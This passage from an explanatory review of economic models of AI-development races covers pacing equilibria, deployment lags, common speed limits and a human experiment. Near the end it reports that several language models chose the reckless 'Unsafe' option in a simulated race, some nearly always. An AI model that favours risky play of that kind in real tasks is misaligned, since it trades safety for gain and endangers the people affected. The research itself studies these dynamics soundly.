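When firms can see and answer each other's moves at once, a firm can't get the 0.417 by speeding up, because its rival immediately races too. It gets 0.345 instead of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms can sustain permanent restraint if each plans to pace until either one speeds up and then race forever, provided both prefer pacing together to racing together. Between the two cutoffs, the threat to race forever is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that will never stop. Above the upper cutoff, firms would not carry out the threat, but they don't need it, because the hazard is high enough that speeding up alone leaves a firm worse off even if its rival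 never responds.

When firms can respond to each other, the prisoner's dilemma becomes something like an assurance game, with one good equilibrium and one bad one. The threat of a race deters firms from speeding up, so no court or regulator has to punish them.

If the firms discount the future little enough, they can also do better than pacing by taking turns to race into the danger zone while the other waits, each trusting that its own turn will come. With the same profit rates and a hazard of 0.9, this works for discount rates just above 1 but below 1.1, so the case is narrow. Still, it shows that firms able to cooperate won't necessarily cooperate on safety.

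### Why a leader waits, and why waiting alone fails

The pacing equilibrium also applies when one firm starts ahead of the other. The follower always races, which raises its profit and does no harm at first, since only the frontier creates a hazard. The leader may slow down and let the follower catch up, after which both advance their capabilities only as fast as safety improves.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a leader that starts on the safety line with a lead of 0.1. If it moves at half speed while its rival moves at full speed, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. During the wait the leader's profit stands still, because its own progress adds exactly what the rival's progress takes away. What the wait is worth depends on what happens next:

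- If the rival then slows down too, the leader's expected profits are worth 0.370 times their present level.
- If the leader never slows, they are worth 0.345.
- If the rival keeps racing after it has caught up, so that the leader has to start racing again, they are worth 0.340.

A leader that slows down gives up its lead so that its rival will hold back. If the rival plans to race regardless, the leader gains only a short period of safety. Two firms in the racing equilibrium are therefore stuck, even though both can see that the other equilibrium is better. Slowing alone is even worse for a firm that is level with its rival, because the rival advances the frontier at the same speed, the hazard stays the same, and the firm that slowed ends up with a payoff of 0.256. To leave the racing equilibrium, the firms have to change what they expect of each other, and neither can do that just by slowing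 down.

At a hazard of 1.2, which is above the upper cutoff, however, racing is worth only 0.313 to the leader, while the same temporary slowdown is worth 0.322 even against a rival that never stops. The leader therefore gains by slowing down, so racing from every position is not an equilibrium above that cutoff.

In the middle region, a large lead makes waiting less attractive. With a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the safety line waits only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29. If the lead is larger, the rival takes too long to reach the line, and the leader prefers to race forever. In most of the one-shot models, a large lead had the opposite effect, because a leader that was far enough ahead could be careful and still win. In this model, the leader must give up its lead before its rival will slow down, and a big lead is worth more than a small one.

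It also matters how early the firms begin, because delay alone can make restraint stop being in everyone's interest. If the firms are level but already past the safety line, they have to stop completely until it catches up, and the models they have already built remain dangerous in the meantime. With a hazard of 0.9, they will wait at most about 0.12 units of time. If they are more than about 0.06 ahead of the line, they race forever, although the same two firms would have kept pace with safety if they had started on it.

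Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit rates, racing from every position is an equilibrium when *g* is 0.5, but not when it is just above 0.55. If *g* falls below 0.1, firms can't sustain pacing at all. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience, provided the hazard grows with distance from the line, because patient firms care more about dangers that come late in a race. But if the hazard is zero on the line and rises in proportion to distance from it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

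### The deployment lag

All this assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*, during which a new model earns no money, creates no risk and stays hidden from the rival.

A firm that cheats can now race for *L* units of time before its rival finds out. The rival then races as well, but the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* for good. With the numbers used above, cheating is worth

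*B*(*L*) = [1 − exp(−2.4*L*)]/2.4 + exp(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first part is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing. Profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in that period, and 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. The second part is the profit after the rival starts to race, when growth drops to 1 and the divisor becomes 2.9. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the value of an ordinary race. With an endless lag it is worth 0.417, as in the table of fixed speeds. Pacing holds as long as cheating is worth no more than 0.4. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to 0.4 gives

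exp(−2.4*L*) = (1/2.4 − 0.4)/(1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.232,

so *L* = 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61. With a longer lag the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard. The same calculation with other constant hazards gives:

| Hazard above the safety line | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
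| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Firms that see only a moderate danger need to watch each other almost continuously, while firms that see a grave danger can tolerate a lot of secrecy.

These figures don't translate into months, because the model's unit of time has no fixed length. If one unit is ten years, firms in the example discount future profits at 30% a year and face a hazard of 9% a year in a race, and the longest lag is about six years. If one unit is one year, the longest lag is about seven months, but firms discount at 300% a year. The more useful result is that anything that reveals internal progress sooner, such as an outside evaluator working inside the company, makes pacing possible in more cases. Firms may still race, because racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

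In the model, hidden systems are also harmless until they are released. AI companies use their newest systems internally, so some of the danger may come earlier. That would make cheating somewhat less tempting, since a company that cheated would face the danger before it earned any of the profit.

### When stopping is for good

A pause may be hard to reverse, because a company that disbands its research teams can't rebuild them quickly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a firm that stops never restarts. It keeps the technology it has, but its profits shrink if its rival continues. In their model, the danger comes only from further development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

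If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends on its own. Even a firm that optimistically assumed its rival would stay exactly where it is would stop once the hazard became high enough. The firms in the model never go past that point, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will notice and stop too. They also go at least as far as a monopolist would.

Competition can make a large difference within those limits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each unit of progress. If two firms split the market evenly regardless of what they build, they stop after about 1 unit, when the hazard is 0.3. If the firm with the better technology wins a larger share, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units, when the hazard could be as high as 0.8.

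This result no longer holds if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses profits while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing and the danger continues. With the earlier profit and discount rates and a hazard fixed at 2.5, racing for ever is worth 0.222 and stopping together at once is worth 0.333. Stopping first is worth more than racing for ever only if the rival finds out within 0.25 units of time on average. If the average delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it is short enough, then under some further conditions both firms always stop eventually, though they overshoot by an amount that shrinks as the average delay gets shorter.

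Faster detection also has a drawback. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and quick detection means it loses little by waiting for that confirmation. This matters most when each firm also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops under any circumstances. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is weak, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever, and the chance falls with the square of the probability that a rival is the kind that never stops. In between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Somewhat better monitoring can then eliminate the first equilibrium by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop, but still better monitoring restores it because a firm then loses little by stopping first.

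### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players, whom Tan mostly takes to be states, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence first. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of deploying it, *q* the probability that it is safe and *K* the loss that each player suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

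*qV* − (1 − *q*)*K* − *I*,

and letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − *q*)*K*. The loss from disaster is the same in both, so it cancels. A player deploys as soon as *qV* exceeds *I*, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *K* is 100. Each player wants to deploy first once *V* passes 20, although deployment doesn't break even until *V* reaches 120. When *V* is 60, the first to deploy expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50, so both rush to be first. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If *K* rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises to 1,020, but the players still deploy at 20.

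Racing gets worse if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. If a player gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%, its expected loss from holding back rises from 50 to 60. It then wants to deploy first at any positive value of *V*, and this incentive grows the more it fears disaster.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares leading with following at a single instant. It assumes that if one player holds back, its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting can't make anyone safer. This assumption separates Tan's model from Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a firm that holds back can lead its rival to do the same and so lower the hazard.

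In Tan's model, time spent on safety research raises *q*. If both players could wait until *q* reached 0.9, with *V* still at 60 and an even chance of being first, each would expect to gain 12 instead of losing 40. Most of that improvement comes from the smaller risk of disaster, so *K* matters again as soon as one player's waiting depends on the other's.

The same cancellation appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model when a firm is level with a rival that will race whatever happens. Racing is then better than slowing down at every level of hazard, because the firm's choice doesn't change the hazard. In that sense Tan describes only one of the two equilibria, the one in which firms race. He justifies this by saying that his players are already in a race, where a rival's acceleration is the default. But firms that are already racing can still respond to a rival's slowdown if they have time. His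 argument fits best where a single deployment decides the outcome and leaves no later round in which to respond, and fits poorly where companies release a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last.

The two models also make different predictions about a frightening but limited accident. Tan expects it to change little, because it raises only *K*, which cancels out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.7 would make restraint newly possible. An estimate above 1 would remove the racing equilibrium.

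They partly agree about monitoring. Tan accepts that a leader has no need to rush if it can confirm that its rival is years away. But he expects that near the end of the race, a laggard that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He proposes sharing the winnings. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the value would lead both players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly.

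### Two firms, a known hazard and safety for free

Fudenberg and Koh prove their three regions for two firms. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that nobody goes past the stopping point works for any number of firms, provided they can all see one another. It is less clear how the threat of renewed racing would work among five companies, when one speeds up slightly and the other four must decide whether to abandon their restraint. In this model, a new entrant well behind the frontier can race without adding to the hazard, so it needs to join the restraint only when it catches up.

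The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety line is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Real companies disagree about both, and here too one less worried firm is enough to prevent restraint. If firm A believes the hazard is 0.9 and firm B believes it is 0.4, B values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races.

Finally, the model assumes that safety progress happens on its own, at no cost to the firms. In reality, companies do much of the safety research, and some of it requires experiments on the most advanced models. If a slowdown in capabilities also slowed that research, *g* would fall just when the firms were relying on it. If the firms moved staff and chips from capabilities to safety, *g* would rise. We can't use the model to predict which would happen, though its results depend closely on it.

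These models also make the simplifying assumption that a firm's top speed never changes. During a real pause, companies and governments could keep buying chips, so anyone who broke the pause later would move faster than before. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this for two countries. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It would take under eight at its starting speed, but it slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy.

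That gives the leader more room to pause than its six-month lead suggests, but the room shrinks if both sides keep adding computing power during the pause. After 24 months of a mutual pause, a follower that secretly resumed development would need only 5.7 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. Because the leader would have less time to notice and respond, deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. These figures depend on assumed values for each country's gains and losses, and they concern states rather than firms. But the same problem would arise in any pause that limits how developers use their chips without limiting how many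 they own.

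## Estimates of what a shared speed limit would change

The models of racing over time show when restraint is possible, but not how many months it would add or how much risk it would remove. Gan estimates both in a November 2026 paper on prizes and shared hazard, by comparing a race with a common rule. The paper covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. In Gan's estimate, three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

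The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project. The forecasting group said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". In the same example, there are three companies, and the group guesses that strict safety regulation could cut the risk to around 40%. Nobody has measured any of this, and Gan works out what would follow if the numbers were right.

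### How the model works

Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, capability research gets 50% and safety research 5%. A company chooses its capability research share once, and its safety share stays fixed. Its total computing power doubles every six months, whatever share it chooses.

Cutting research delays progress less than one might expect. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, and a company that waits has more computing power later. If *x* is the research share, the length of the takeoff period in months, *T*, follows from

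2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*).

If companies use 50% of their computing power for research, the period lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% extends it to only 22.1 months, and extending it to 69 months requires cutting the share to about 0.06%. A company's total computing power grows about 2,900-fold over those 69 months, so by the end, even 0.06% of it is more than the company's entire computing power at the start.

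Danger comes from running a model of a given capability, which adds danger every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds danger with every step up. Safety research reduces both, and what companies learn early also protects them later. In the baseline, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later level of capability. Delay therefore lets companies reach each level knowing more about safety, but it also makes them spend longer at that level.

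Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*. It is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe, and one of 0.06 means a 6% chance. Gan stops adding up hazard when the takeoff period ends, assuming that a very capable AI still under control could help make its successors safe.

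### When is another month worth it?

A disaster at any company ruins all of them. If there is no disaster, each company keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.

In Gan's baseline, each business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. With three companies tied, each has an expected payoff of 2 if there is no disaster. If one company arrives a month later than the others, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5%. Waiting a month for its money costs another 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year, so the total loss is 2.75%.

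In return, the company's own systems become less dangerous. They account for only a third of the industry's hazard, so the cumulative hazard falls by *V*/3. The company gains from the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

If all three companies arrive a month later, no company's chance of winning changes and the hazard falls by the full *V*. The only loss is the 0.25% from waiting. A month's delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.05 is therefore well worth taking together, though no company would take it alone.

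For any number of equal companies, the conditions for accepting another month are

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p* for a racing company, and *V* ≥ *r* under a common rule.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and *k* is the sensitivity of the contest, or how much a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival. The symbol *p*, which stood for a probability in the assurance game, is now the prize's share of everything the companies could win. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *k* = 7.5% and *p* = 0.5, a racing company requires 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

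Gan's model does not explain why companies race as fast as they do. Gan assumed that they put half their computing power into research, then set *k* so that doing so would be their best choice. Impatience and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75% of the 8.25%, so the prize has to account for the rest in the model.

### What a common rule achieves

Once *k* is set, Gan can change the rules or the number of companies and calculate what happens:

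| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
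| Three companies, contest twice as sensitive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table is the one that gives the companies the highest joint payoff. That payoff excludes what customers lose by waiting for better AI, which would favour a faster pace, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour a slower one. The rule requires companies to keep doubling their computing power for almost six years while using hardly any of it to develop better models, and investors might not fund that.

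The 12-month limit is probably closer to what one country could do alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In Gan's model, the first 12 months of delay lower the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, and the next 39 months lower it by another 41. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. This fits Gan's result but is weak evidence for it, because Lifland belongs to the group that supplied Gan's inputs.

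A better-designed rule might achieve more in the same 12 months. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late in the takeoff, because a constant limit on research adds most of its extra time early, when the available AI is less useful for safety research. Gan's baseline can't show this advantage, because companies in it learn as much from a month of safety research when their models are weak as when they are strong.

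The number of companies matters because each new one is another rival to win the prize from, and because each company then bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. The value of a month that a racing company requires rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Gan gives each new company its own computing power but assumes the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided fixed resources among more firms. If each company in Gan's model instead added a fixed amount of danger, each might do less research in a larger field, but the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

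The 95% research shares are less believable because, with 5% for safety, they leave no computing power for customers. This doesn't lower payoffs for the companies in Gan's model, since customer revenue isn't counted, but real companies need that revenue to pay for chips.

### The prize and the hazard externality

Two things make companies race faster than a common rule would allow. First, they compete for the prize. Sharing the winnings, as Tan proposes, would weaken that competition. Second, no company fully accounts for the danger it creates for the others (the hazard externality). Making companies compensate one another for that danger would shrink this externality.

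If the prize stopped depending on speed, companies would use only 0.33% of their computing power for research. The takeoff would last 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. Removing the contest would therefore achieve about 91% of what the common rule achieves, so the externality looks minor.

The contest accounts for less of the improvement if we remove the externality first. Each company then counts all the danger from its own research but still competes for the prize. It accepts another month when *V* reaches 2.75%, uses 3.1% of its computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest next produces the remaining 39% of the improvement. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65%.

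The two forces multiply each other, so the order matters, and racing at 50% requires both. A company that counts only a third of the danger it adds needs hazard to fall three times as much to make up for any private sacrifice, including a worse chance at the prize.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate for an AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Racing companies require a month of delay to reduce the risk by 1.7%, about seven times the reduction the common rule requires. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement if it is done first and 20% if it is done second, or 44% on average, so the externality now accounts for the larger share. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate has more reason to make companies bear the harm they cause than someone who accepts the 75% estimate.

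### What one company can achieve

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies limits its research while the other two remain free to choose:

| Limit on research | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company accepts the limit | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one company adopts the limit alone, it achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if it applied to everyone. Most of that reduction doesn't depend on how rivals react. If they stayed at 50% while the company dropped to 0.06%, the risk would still fall to about 61%, because one of three sources of danger would have almost disappeared.

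In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, only the most advanced system is dangerous, so a company that is level with its rival doesn't lower the hazard by slowing down alone. If the most advanced system creates most of the danger in practice, Gan's figures overstate the benefit of slowing down alone, except perhaps for a company well in the lead.

When one company slows down, its rivals may speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose from a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But if its chance of winning was well below one half, an extra month of speed now also raises that chance by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. With *N* companies starting level, a slight slowdown by one makes the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a company's business, and speed up if it is worth less. The threshold is 0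 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan's baseline has three companies and a prize worth three times each business, which is at the threshold, so slight restraint by one company has no effect on its rivals. If the prize were somewhat smaller, they would speed up.

A voluntary pledge by all three companies would collapse in this model. At the pace set by the common rule, a company that secretly arrives a month early adds about 0.08% to the cumulative hazard and gains 2.75% in money and odds. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and sets no speed limit. But the companies in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't threaten to resume racing.

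### Smaller slowdowns

In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by six weeks while continuing other research. Lifland calculated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer.

A waiting period between training a model and using it for AI research would do more. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Dario Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the median effects as follows, assuming that the 14-day wait lasts throughout the takeoff period and that the longer one applies from January 2027 to every improvement in a model:

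| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found similar delays for superintelligence. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result doesn't test that model.

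Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much a delay of this size might reduce risk. Cutting every company's research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by four months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 66%. A waiting period would spread the delay differently, so its effect on risk could be larger or smaller.

### Why companies race faster when safety improves

If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger left to remove, another month of delay would be worth less to companies. They would still require an 8.25% return from it, so they would speed up until delay was worth that much again. Research would rise from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would end up at 66%. In the cases Gan tried, the speedup cancelled between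 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

Forcing companies to spend more on safety has a similar effect. When racing companies must put 10% into safety, they raise research to 59% and the risk is 67.5%. When they must put in 25%, they spend the remaining 75% on research and the risk is 53.6%. This again leaves nothing for customers, so real companies would probably speed up less. A common rule with the same 25% for safety would lower the risk to 4.1%.

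The AI Futures Project's proposal would avoid much of this offset because it would require companies to use 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every company's capability research to 5% lowers the risk to 40%, even if safety research stays at its original 5%. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety work to improve capabilities too, and counts this as another 5% spent on capability research. If capability research is limited to 10% and safety research again stays at 5%, the risk in Gan's model is 52%.

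Companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers, so they would move all that computing power into safety research if Gan did not fix the amount. With the amount fixed, the model cannot show competition pushing companies to cut safety work, which is the central problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Where the model stops working

For some inputs, no value of *k* makes three companies race at the assumed 50%:

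| Input | Baseline | No fit |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Below about 13 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Below about 11.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | Above about 49% |
| Share of the danger that comes from running models | 50% | Above about 79% |

A shorter takeoff period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so staying longer at any level of capability becomes more dangerous. In the 18-month baseline, an extra month removes 10.8% of hazard through added knowledge and adds 2.6% through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff period, the figures are 11.0% and 6.4%. In that shorter period, if its rivals race at 50%, a company does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than at speeds in between.

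A short takeoff period is a serious possibility. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If nobody had fully automated software engineering by the time they wrote in November 2026, reaching that level before 2028 would mean a takeoff period of less than 14 months.

The case for a common rule holds despite the failure to fit. If Gan keeps *k* at its baseline value instead of refitting it, companies facing a nine-month takeoff period race at 95%, and the chance of catastrophe is 77%, compared with 10% under a common rule. With a 36-month period, they race at 33%, and the chance of catastrophe is 66%, compared with 4% under a common rule.

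The main calculation also doesn't apply if the danger is too low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10%, another month of delay at the assumed racing speed is worth only 0.63%. That is less than the 0.75% that impatience and the externality alone require, so companies would race faster than assumed even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%. Gan points out that the figure for a full-speed takeoff period should be higher than these general estimates, but many researchers may still put the risk too low for the main calculation to apply.

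Delay can also increase the danger. If companies learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them down. With safety research three quarters as productive as in the baseline, companies race at 95% speed and the chance of catastrophe is 89%, but a common rule still lowers that chance to about 7%. At half the baseline productivity, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three companies choose the same speed. Gan set the baseline so that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had guessed 40% for a system of safety assessments, and Gan assumed that a year's pause would achieve the same result.

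## Experiments with people and language models playing a race

In the models so far, each company works out its best strategy and follows it. People often don't, so researchers have also run experiments with human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 340 people complete a simulated race in pairs for small amounts of money. They adapted the rules from *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of AI developers who can follow safety precautions or ignore them.

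### The rules

Each player runs a company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves them 1.5. Each also earns 1 point that round if both choose Safe, or 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

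Unsafe choices raise the risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player has earned in the race. The risk is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% risk. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so losers keep their round-by-round earnings however often they chose Unsafe.

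### What the payoffs predict

Suppose first that each player picks one option and sticks to it for the whole race. Over nine rounds, two Safe players expect 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two Unsafe players expect 50 + 18 = 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. If only one plays Unsafe, it expects 100 + 21.6 = 121.6, multiplied by the same chance, and its Safe rival gets 5.4. Fernández Domingos and Han used three maximum risks, which give these expected payoffs:

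| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Playing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns more than playing Safe if 121.6 × (1 − *R*) is more than 59, which is true when the maximum risk, *R*, is below 51.5%. Against an Unsafe rival, it earns more if 68 × (1 − *R*) is more than 5.4, which is true below 92.1%. The only equilibrium below 51.5% is therefore for both to play Unsafe. Below 13.2%, there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. From 13.2% to 51.5%, two Safe players would earn more, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria. This is an assurance game, so the result depends on what the players expect of each other. Above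 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to play Safe.

A player needs much less trust in its rival to choose Safe at 90% than at 60%. At 60%, it should choose Safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

This changes once players can react to each other. A player can choose Unsafe in the first round and then copy its rival's previous move. Against a rival who always plays Safe, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this player's risk is 10% and it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium when such copying is possible. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can deter this kind of cheating because they respond at once, but here a rival can only respond a round later, when the cheater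 already has the half-step lead it needs to win the whole prize.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after opening with Safe or with Unsafe. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, both players choose Unsafe almost throughout in every equilibrium, so at 60% the outcome no longer depends on the players' expectations. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to open with Safe and then copy each other. A player who uses this strategy against a rival who always plays Unsafe stays half a step behind and loses, but keeps 16.6 points in a nine-round race. The winner has a 90% chance of losing everything, so its expected score is only 11.8 points.

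### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Most of those who didn't finish ran out of time, and 27 failed a test on the rules. People who finished were paid £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, at a rate of £2 per 100 points. Each pair played at one of the three risk levels, and the screen showed both players' last moves and their progress, earnings and risk so far.

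From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would be. A winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time at a maximum risk of 90% had about a 51% chance of losing everything. People's willingness to gamble, which the experimenters measured beforehand by offering a choice of six bets, didn't predict their choices.

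The difference between 10% and the two higher levels is statistically significant, but the experimenters added the 10% condition only after seeing how people behaved in the others. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the players at 10% and 23% at 60%, although nationality had no clear effect on choices.

People's choices depended more on their rival's last move. In a regression that also accounts for position in the race and the player's own last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The analysis Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Its effect is less than half as large as the one in the comparable regression in their main analysis, and just short of statistical significance.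 Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect differences in how reckless the pairs were.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, which is barely statistically significant. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A regression that doesn't separate these cases finds no clear effect of position. Any such effect is hard to isolate because choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many who favoured it from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all these findings about rivals and position are exploratory and don't establish cause.

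### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%. The next table compares people with the other five models, and with an evolutionary model in which simulated players tend to copy strategies that earn more:

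| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
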